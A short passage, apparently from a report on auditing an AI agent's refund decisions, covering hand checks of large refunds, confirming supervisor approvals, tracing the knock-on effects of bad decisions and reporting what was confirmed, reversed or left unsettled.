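| Inputs missing or unconfirmed | Asks a person to check, starting with the largest amounts |

If 5% of the 4,800 refunds were above $200, supervisors can check all 240 by hand and sample the rest. They should ask each supervisor named in an approval whether she gave it, because a forged approval with a valid signature would pass the rerun.

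Rechecking also has to trace the effects of each bad decision. A false refund may have led the agent to close a complaint, change a customer's balance or send a note to another agent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that any claim of recovery list which affected items have been repaired and tested, and which remain out of reach. The shop might report to its accountant that it confirmed 4,650 decisions, reversed 30 and couldn't settle 120 because the original order records no longer exist.
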